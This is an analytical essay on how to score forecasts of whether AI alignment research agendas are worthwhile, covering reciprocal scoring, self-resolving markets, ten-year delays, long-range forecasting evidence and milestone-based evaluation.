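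To test the incentives, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, share prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. They told one group that the five people closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each. In a second group, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with excellent records in an earlier forecasting tournament. A third group entered a lottery for the same prizes, regardless of accuracy.

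The table gives each group's error in standard deviations relative to the average of the lottery group. Lower numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

| Measure of error | Scored on outcomes | Scored on the panel | Lottery | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, median person | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.87 |
| Best guess, average | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| Whole range of forecasts, median person | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.82 |

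On the main measure (first row), the two scored groups performed almost identically (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. On the measure in the third row, people scored on the panel did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). The panel-scored group spent about as long on the task, so the promise of a peer-based score did not reduce their effort.

It is the best experiment so far on this kind of scoring, but the conditions were favourable. Participants were predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, who they had good reason to think knew more than they did. The organizers had also offered the superforecasters prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, which gave them their own reason to get the answers right. No one could offer a panel such prizes for agenda X. Lehmann points out that the experiment's setup differs from having two equal groups predict each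 other.

### Forecasting what would have happened otherwise

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the scheme to estimate the effects of alternative policies. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each predicted US deaths from Covid under existing policies, then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The estimated effect of each was the difference between the two forecasts.

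The organizers told the forecasters to assume that each policy took effect at once and everything else stayed the same. Without that instruction, a forecaster asked how many people will die "if the government requires masks" may reason that the government will require them only if the epidemic gets worse, and so predict more deaths with masks than without. A question about AI risk "if funders support agenda X" has the same problem, because funders may support it only if the danger looks serious. It would be better to ask how the risk would change if the staff and money of agenda X moved to agenda Y tomorrow. The answer is an estimate of the difference made, including the part that depends on B₀ and H₀ (the benefits and harms if the same people and money had gone to something else), which no proxy measure can provide.

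The two teams ranked the effects of the policies on 2020 deaths very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody could check those effects, but the forecasts of deaths under existing policies could be checked. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. The actual number was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile, so the error was not extreme. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Both medians were too low, which no one could have told from the teams' close agreement on the ranking.

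The study was meant to show that the scheme makes forecasters honest. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, seven of the 19 experienced forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome and no outside panel. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports, adds what she knows, and reports a new probability. After each report, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The final report then serves as the outcome.

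Write r_i for the final probability of answer i, and q_i for the probability a trader gives it. She receives

sum over the answers of r_i × ln(q_i / previous q_i)

For a yes/no question the sum has two terms. If she moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.70 and the final report is 0.65, she gets

0.65 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.35 × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.04

If the final report is 0.50, the same move loses 0.09. She breaks even at about 0.60, so she can still profit if later traders think she went somewhat too far. With a final report of 1 or 0, the formula becomes the ordinary logarithmic market scoring rule.

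She does best to report the final probability she expects. If the traders after her are honest and believe her, they will start from what she knows and add their own evidence, which on average should move the estimate neither up nor down. She therefore expects the final probability to equal the one she believes now.

But a trader can also influence the final report. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 0.50, and the first trader's private evidence could move her belief to either 0.49 or 0.99. It moves her to 0.49. The second and last trader has almost no evidence and will believe whatever she reports. Honestly reporting 0.49 earns her almost nothing, but if she reports 0.99, the second trader follows her and she earns 0.64.

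To prevent this, the last k traders get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid by the formula. Anyone paid by the formula is then followed by at least k traders, whose evidence reduces the effect of a lie on the final report. Because the market closes at random, traders can't tell who will be last. If an organizer wants about 20 traders paid by the formula and chooses k = 5, the market should close with probability 1/25 after each report. Every trader then has an 82% chance of being paid by the formula, however late she arrives.

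But five is far too few to guarantee honesty. Suppose each trader's only evidence is a hint that is right 70% of the time. The bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove requires 45 later traders to ensure a false report can't shift the expected final estimate by more than one percentage point. If the hints are right only 60% of the time, it requires 149. The bound is cautious, so fewer traders might be enough, but the Manifold markets on five alignment programmes had 20 to 31 traders each.

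Traders could also all repeat the opening number. That is stable too, since nobody gains by being the only one to change it. But it pays them nothing, so they have a reason to prefer honest trading.

### When everyone is wrong together

The proof of honesty needs two main assumptions. The first is a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence, all the traders assign the same probabilities, including to what evidence the others might see. The second is that the traders' evidence is independent given the truth, so once we know whether the agenda is worthwhile, learning what one trader saw wouldn't help us predict what another saw. The traders must also be rational and indifferent to risk, and nobody's evidence can be worthless or overwhelming.

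Srinivasan and colleagues note that the theory of ordinary prediction markets uses nearly the same assumptions, but breaking them has different consequences. An ordinary market eventually pays according to what happened, so traders who were wrong lose money, while a market that settles itself pays according to what the last trader thinks.

Independence can fail because people read the same things. Suppose three traders have read the same persuasive essay in favour of an agenda, and the essay is a hint of the 70% kind. They have only one hint between them, so the estimate should move from 0.50 to 0.70. If each trader treats the essay as new evidence, they push the estimate to 0.93.

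Suppose the agenda is worthless but everyone in the field believes in it, so the final report is 0.90. One trader moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.90. Later, a dissenter who has found the flaw moves it from 0.90 to 0.10, and the next trader, who is unconvinced, moves it back to 0.90.

| Trader | Payment on the final report | Payment if the truth were known |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, 0.50 to 0.90 | +0.37 | −1.61 |
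| Dissenter, 0.90 to 0.10 | −1.76 | +2.20 |

The dissenter loses almost five times as much as the believer gains, and if she can foresee that, she will stay at 0.90. In theory, a rational trader who came after her would work out what she had seen and adjust for it, but in practice that trader sees only a number and may reasonably conclude that she is a crank or trying to manipulate the market. The market would need to let her publish her argument, and other traders would have to be willing to check it.

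### Experiments with markets

Lehmann reviews two experiments with similar markets. In one, online recruits watched balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. Markets that paid according to the closing price were as accurate as markets that paid according to the true share. But many traders failed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may not have noticed which kind of market they were in. The draws were also independent, which opinions about research are unlikely to be. The other experiment had only 78 participants. Its self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes/no questions they did no better than chance.

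A real market once paid out this way by accident. Forsell and colleagues (2019) had psychologists bet on whether 24 published findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large replication project. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid the traders according to the final prices, and no trader objected. Lehmann rightly says this is no evidence for self-settling markets, because the traders bet expecting to be paid on the results.

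The results did arrive later, so paying traders on final prices can be compared with paying them on results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports an average final price of 0.644, while 11 of the 24 findings (46%) replicated. Someone who had bought a contract on every finding at 50 cents would have made about 14 cents per contract if paid on the final prices and lost about 4 cents if paid on the results. Findings with higher prices were still more likely to replicate, with a rank correlation of 0.755. Across four such projects with 103 findings, the average price was 0.627 and 49% replicated, so the optimism was not limited to one market.

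As in the Covid study, the traders were better at comparing cases than at estimating the overall level. That might be good enough for a funder who only has to rank agendas, provided the traders aren't more optimistic about one school of research than another.

DARPA's SCORE programme had thousands of claims to assess, far more than anyone could replicate. A recruiting notice on LessWrong, *help forecast study replication in this social science*, offered over $100,000 in prizes for forecasts on 3,000 recent claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers never replicated most of them, but where they did, an organizer can score the same forecasts both against the other forecasters and against the result, and see whether the same people do well on both. Organizers can't run this check on forecasts of the overall value of alignment agendas.

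### What informed people believe

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) planned to use reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. Forecasters would learn within days how well they had predicted another team's view of the next 25 years. Karger and his coauthors acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions rather than the truth.

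The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring in 2022. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Someone who predicted both medians perfectly would have earned an excellent score without knowing which was closer to the truth. The gap also shows that a common prior is unrealistic for questions of this kind.

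Asking for both numbers was nevertheless a good decision. If experts had given only one number and been rewarded for matching the other group, an expert who believed 6% would have had a reason to report 1%, which would have hidden the disagreement. A funder could ask two schools of alignment research for both numbers too. If each school predicts the other's median for agenda X badly, some of their disagreement is probably misunderstanding, and a discussion may help. If they predict each other well and still disagree, they need new evidence. When all the schools agree, peer-based scoring can't reveal that they are all wrong. For example, sparse autoencoders looked much less promising after researchers compared them with linear probes, and scoring the enthusiasts of 2024 against one another would not have produced that comparison.

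At best, these methods can reveal what informed people honestly believe. That would have some value, because researchers may publicly praise an agenda they privately think is hopeless, especially if its leaders review their grant applications. But anonymity might work just as well, and it is easier to explain than these scoring methods.

Lehmann concludes that he cannot yet recommend using these mechanisms in science, policy or business. He blames the weak evidence mainly on their complexity, which keeps participants from understanding how honesty would benefit them. He argues that researchers should judge each mechanism by whether it improves on simply asking people. One of the more encouraging results comes from a simple bet on what other people would choose. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra work to see a marble from the right box. Those betting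 on other people's choices did more of this work than those without an incentive, but less than those betting on the truth.

In alignment, peer scoring may be most useful for filling gaps in a record that also contains real outcomes. Lehmann describes a method that scores forecasters against outcomes on resolved questions and against their peers on open ones. In data from one past tournament, the peer-based part helped a great deal in identifying good forecasters early, but in another it hardly helped. A funder could try the method on a mix of questions about agenda X, such as whether its main result will replicate by 2028 and whether it will have made the field safer by 2036. The replication result would at least show whether forecasters who agree with their peers about 2036 are accurate on a question whose outcome can be checked.

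## What a ten-year wait does to the scoring of problem choice

Peer-based scoring can reward forecasters within days, but only for agreeing with one another. Rewards for being right about agenda X have to wait for the panel in January 2037. This delay changes what forecasters have an incentive to report and limits what anyone can learn from their scores.

### Money in a ten-year bet

If a safe account pays 5% interest a year, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰ = 61 cents now, because 61 cents in the account would grow to a dollar by then. For a funder who pays by a proper scoring rule, the delay multiplies the value of every possible payment by 0.61. As with random audits, the honest forecast is still the best one because all the payments shrink in the same proportion. To keep the stakes the same, the funder can promise $16.29 in 2037 for every $10 it would have paid at once.

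Prediction markets have more trouble, because traders put up their own money. Suppose a "yes" contract on the panel's verdict trades at 10 cents, and a trader is certain that the panel will say no. She can buy a "no" contract for 90 cents and collect a dollar in 2037, a gain of 11%. The bank would pay her 63% over the same period, so she leaves the price alone. A "no" contract earns more than the bank only if it costs less than 61 cents, which requires a "yes" price above 39 cents. The contract on a worthless agenda could therefore trade at up to 39 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct the price.

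At a price of 50 cents, a trader would bet only if she put the probability above 81% or below 19%. If most agendas are unlikely to succeed, nearly all the interesting prices fall in the range where nobody has a reason to sell. The exchange can fix this by investing the stakes and paying out the interest with the winnings. The winner of a one-dollar contract would then receive $1.63, and our trader's 90 cents would again return 11% more than a bank deposit.

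### Five choices in a decade

Suppose a researcher with good judgement picks the better of two agendas 60% of the time, while someone who flips a coin picks it 50% of the time. We want a test that passes the coin-flipper only 5% of the time and the good researcher 80% of the time. The number of independent choices it needs is roughly

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 150

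where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. A researcher who makes five such choices in a decade would need 300 years. Somebody who was right 80% of the time would need only about 15 choices, but that is still thirty years.

Five results are very weak evidence of good judgement. The coin-flipper gets all five right 3% of the time and the good researcher 8% of the time, so even a perfect record multiplies the odds that someone has good judgement by only 2.5.

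Forecasting other people's agendas raises the number of results, but agendas that people judge in the same year share the luck of the same decade. A forecaster who favoured methods for examining large language models will look wise about dozens of agendas if such models still dominate in 2036, and foolish about all of them if something else has replaced them. Let ρ be the correlation between being right about one agenda and being right about another. Then n agendas provide as much evidence as

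n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, 150 agendas are worth about 9, and no number of agendas is worth more than 10. Comparing two forecasters on the same agendas removes the luck that affects both of them equally, but not the luck of having backed the school that the decade happened to favour.

### A score for someone who has changed

A funder reading the scores in 2037 wants to know whose judgement to trust about current problems, but the scores measure how well people judged the problems of 2026. By then, some forecasters will have improved, and others will still be applying lessons from systems that no one uses any more. Suppose that a person's skill at problem choice correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next, and that these yearly correlations multiply. Over ten years the correlation falls to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the scores correlated at 0.5 with skill in 2026, they would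 correlate at only about 0.17 with skill in 2036.

Practice on questions that resolve quickly doesn't necessarily prepare forecasters for ones that resolve slowly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term forecasts but may be a bad one over longer periods.

The judges change too. A panel's verdict can shift when one school grows at the expense of another, as in the earlier example, and some judges will have died or lost interest. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) describes a question about whether two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction. Two named people were to settle it, with three named physicists to take over if those two disagreed. A ten-year question needs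 a longer list of reserves, ideally with a rule for replacing them that doesn't depend on who is winning.

### Payments that nobody can collect

Discounting preserves the incentive to forecast honestly only if a delayed dollar loses the same share of its value in every outcome. In Lehmann's example of a firm that may go bankrupt, a dollar paid afterwards is worth nothing in one of the two outcomes. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

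Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.2 probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036, and that nobody will be around to pay her if it does. The funder has promised her $10 × (1 − Brier penalty). If she reports 0.2, she expects 0.8 × $10 × (1 − 0.04) = $7.68. If she reports zero, she expects 0.8 × $10 = $8.00. Doubling the reward also doubles the advantage of the false report.

The same incentive distorts forecasts that don't mention catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks agenda X is as likely as not to be worthwhile, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it is and 25% if it isn't. She can collect only if there is no catastrophe, and in that case the agenda is worthwhile with probability 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.375) = 0.56. She therefore maximizes her expected payout by reporting 0.56 instead of 0.5. Forecasters would overrate the agendas whose failure is most dangerous.

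A commenter on a prediction market about whether anyone would solve interpretability by 2028 asked how it would resolve if a misaligned AI took over and then solved the problem for itself. The market's creator hadn't considered this, because an AI capable of a takeover by then seemed extremely unlikely. The creator answered that the market would resolve yes if people solved interpretability with a lot of help from AI. If AI killed everyone first, the market would be void or perhaps resolve no, since the interpretability agenda would have been too slow. It would probably also be void if people solved alignment without interpretability and came to understand the models only later.

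Whether a catastrophe voids the market or resolves it to "no" makes little difference to the price. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, the chance that catastrophe comes first is 20%, and the chance of neither is 70%. If catastrophe voids the market, the price should be 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. If catastrophe counts as a "no", the price should be 0.10, but holders of "no" contracts can't spend their winnings after a catastrophe, so the price will still be about 0.125. Voiding the market after a success without interpretability is more questionable, because the author wanted the price to show whether people thought the agenda was good, and learning that nobody needed it would be evidence about that.

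One remedy is for a funder to pay the pessimist $100 up front in 2026, which she repays with interest in 2037 if there has been no catastrophe. At 5% a year, a funder who is sure of survival needs at least $163 back. The pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that she will never have to repay, so she will agree to repay up to $204. The most she will agree to repay reveals her probability of catastrophe. But the funder has to trust her to have the money ten years later, and someone who expects a catastrophe may be a poor credit risk.

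### The record of long-range forecasts

Even honest forecasters may not be able to predict ten years ahead. Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least that far in advance and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true of several decades depending on how many users count as wide access. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and the organizers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the forecasts afterward.

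He also commissioned a study that aimed to check at least 400 old forecasts. It shows that even when a forecast is precise and concerns something anyone could count, its score can depend on the scoring rule. The study treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, a rule the forecasters had never seen. In 1978, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The study gave a 1975 forecast about the antennas that would track deep-space probes in 1985 an error of 13 years, because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

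The best data come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book on expert political judgement. Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. People often cite this work as showing that accuracy falls to chance within five years, but Muehlhauser was surprised by how small the difference between the two figures was.

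Some of Tetlock's questions had much longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-educated people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

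| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier penalty | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier penalty | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the penalty for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The specialists had no advantage over the others on borders, but on nuclear weapons they even beat a rule that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

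The evidence that experts can see 25 years ahead is weaker than the number of questions suggests. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' advantage in spotting changes rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and say that they posed easy questions in a calm period, whereas alignment research is fast-moving and unsettled. The contrast between the study's two subjects is more useful to a funder, because it means that expertise in a field doesn't guarantee an advantage in forecasting it.

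The same specialists also gave nuclear war a lower probability than the other forecasters did, and scored better because none occurred. If nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average penalty would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks, but its harsher penalties can be applied only if someone survives the disaster to do the scoring.

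Newer results come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts disagreed about the chance of human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On these questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Their accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a funder who listened only to the most accurate participants would get about the same risk estimates as one who listened to everyone. Short-term skill may still help with long-term forecasts, but nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

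### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored much sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's after 18 months. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

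Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62%, but the result was 82%.

Todd had expected progress to fall back to its slower earlier trend, and he had misjudged how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A researcher who makes an equally simple mistake in judging alignment agendas could repeat it for a decade before a panel pointed it out.

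Todd could do this because benchmark scores are public. But predicting them correctly isn't enough to know what to work on. Someone who predicted the 94% exactly would still have to decide whether it made interpretability more urgent or less useful.

### Forecasting next year's forecast

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting a later forecast. For a question about nuclear war by 2100, the organizers would ask what probability forecasters will give in five years, then repeat the question with a new five-year target when that date arrives. For agenda X, forecasters could predict each December what the median forecast will be the following December, and the last group would predict the panel's verdict, so each prediction could be scored after a year.

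A well-calibrated forecaster who expects to say 0.4 next year should say 0.4 now. A chain of forecasts therefore rewards anyone who notices that the consensus is drifting predictably. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Someone who had spotted the pattern early could have bet that the next year's forecasts would be higher, without waiting for the technology to arrive.

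But chains give people little reason to reveal a flaw that others will be slow to accept. Suppose the median forecast for a worthless agenda is 0.9, and each year there is a 10% chance that its flaw becomes widely known and the median drops to 0.1. A forecaster who already knows about the flaw expects next year's median to be

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and that is what she should report, although she is almost sure the agenda is worthless. Compared with repeating the consensus, her knowledge lowers her expected squared error by (0.90 − 0.82)² = 0.0064. If the organizers scored her once on the median ten years later, she would report 0.38 and gain 0.27. Ten yearly rounds would earn her only about 0.04 in total, because the squared error rewards one large correction far more than many small ones, and her advantage ends when the flaw becomes known.

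How much the forecasts move also shows how much of the answer a chain has captured. If a well-calibrated forecast starts at 0.3, the squares of all its later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. If the median for agenda X moves by three points a year for ten years, the squares of those moves add up to 0.009, which is about 4% of that total, and the other 96% would still have to come from the panel.

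### Dated milestones

Another way to shorten the wait is to split the agenda into steps that people can check as they occur. Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe a version that the Federation of American Scientists tried on proposals in the life sciences. Reviewers estimate how likely each milestone is and how valuable it would be. When each milestone builds on the last, the expected value of the project is

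sum over the milestones of (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) × P(mᵢ)

where P(mᵢ) is the probability of reaching milestone i, uᵢ is the total value of having got that far, and u₀ is zero. For agenda X the milestones might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Milestone | Chance, given the one before | Overall chance | Overall chance if the staff and money go to agenda Y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, an outside team replicates the main result | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
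| By the end of 2031, the method finds a fault that testers have hidden in a leading model | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4 |
| By the end of 2034, two AI companies have each delayed a release because of what the method found | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 20 |

If agenda X is supported, the expected value of its milestones is 1 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.30 + 16 × 0.12 = 3.42 units. If the staff and money went to agenda Y instead, that expected value would be 1.46 units, because other people might still reach some of the milestones. Supporting agenda X therefore adds 1.96 units.

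Forecasters get their first scores in early 2029. If 40 agendas had these chances, about 40 first milestones would come due, then 24 second ones and 12 third ones, since nobody can test a later step if an earlier one failed. That makes 76 results by 2035, compared with 12 panel verdicts in 2037. However, the last step accounts for 56% of the expected value but produces the fewest results, so forecasters would have the fewest scores on the step where accuracy matters most.

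The method could also help separate problem choice from the quality of the work. Wu and Dworkin use an idea from the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, which is to split each probability into the chance that the result is possible at all and the chance that the team will achieve it if it is. The 0.6 for the first milestone might be 0.75 × 0.8. If the milestone then fails, there is a 63% chance (0.25/0.40) that the idea was wrong; otherwise, the team fell short. The failure alone doesn't establish which of these happened, so someone has to investigate or wait for another team to try.

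The last column of the table still depends on a judgement of worth. If agenda Y would produce 1.5 units with the same staff and money, agenda X is the better choice, at 1.96. But a forecaster who accepts every probability in the table and values the third milestone at 5 units instead of 20 gets only 0.91 for agenda X, and should prefer agenda Y. Knowing which milestones were reached would not settle that disagreement. In the pilot, experts were to score impact after each project had ended, on a scale from 1 to 10 where each extra point means twice the impact. A two-point difference between experts on that scale is a factor of four, the same as the difference between 5 and 20 units.

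If agenda X gets the money, nobody can score the fourth column either. Wu and Dworkin avoided the question in their pilot by choosing projects that universities and companies were unlikely to pursue and assuming that nobody else would achieve the same results. The argument over human feedback shows how risky that assumption would be for alignment. They also left out the value of negative results to save reviewers' time, and warned that the method is harder to use when researchers are free to change direction, as alignment researchers often do.

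Open Philanthropy's staff have made forecasts about their own grants for years. Wu and Dworkin know of no other grantmaker that has publicized doing so, and report that the forecasts do not directly influence which grants Open Philanthropy makes. Muehlhauser explains that staff write most of the questions quickly while filling in a form, and that many are too imprecise to judge. This is partly because the things that matter most to the decision are often almost impossible to state precisely, or would take too much work to. A milestone such as "two companies have each delayed a release" is easy to check partly because it leaves out whether the delays made anyone safer.

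AI forecasters could fill in tables like this one for hundreds of agendas at little cost. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems around late 2025, Alexander reports, they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, to study forecasts of what would have happened under a different decision. Researchers can score these forecasts by reloading a saved game, changing one decision and seeing what difference it makes. They can never do this for agenda X, and nobody knows how well skill at the game carries over to research.

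### Would faster research shorten the wait?

AI is already speeding up some research. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

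These figures measure how fast models improve at tasks with clear answers, not how fast anyone learns whether an alignment agenda was worth pursuing. Suppose the ten-year wait for agenda X consists of four years of research and six years in which companies adopt the method and people see what difference it makes. Doubling the speed of the research alone would shorten the wait to eight years. A factor of 1.1 would shorten it to 9.6 years, and a factor of 2.9 to 7.4. To get the wait down to five years, adoption and its consequences would have to speed up too.

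Choosing and judging research may also speed up less than carrying it out. METR published further tests later that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. Such slow feedback makes it hard to score people's judgement and hard to train that judgement into a model.

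A more drastic acceleration could also end the wait by revealing, long before 2036, whether today's alignment methods work on very powerful systems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, AI capable of fully improving itself may be less than a year away. If the alignment methods failed on such systems, however, nobody might survive to pay the forecasters.

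Even a gentler acceleration makes the panel's task harder in one respect. If everyone's research goes twice as fast, rivals do the same work after half the delay. The panel meets sooner, but the difference it has to detect is half as large unless the yearly benefits or harms grow to compensate.
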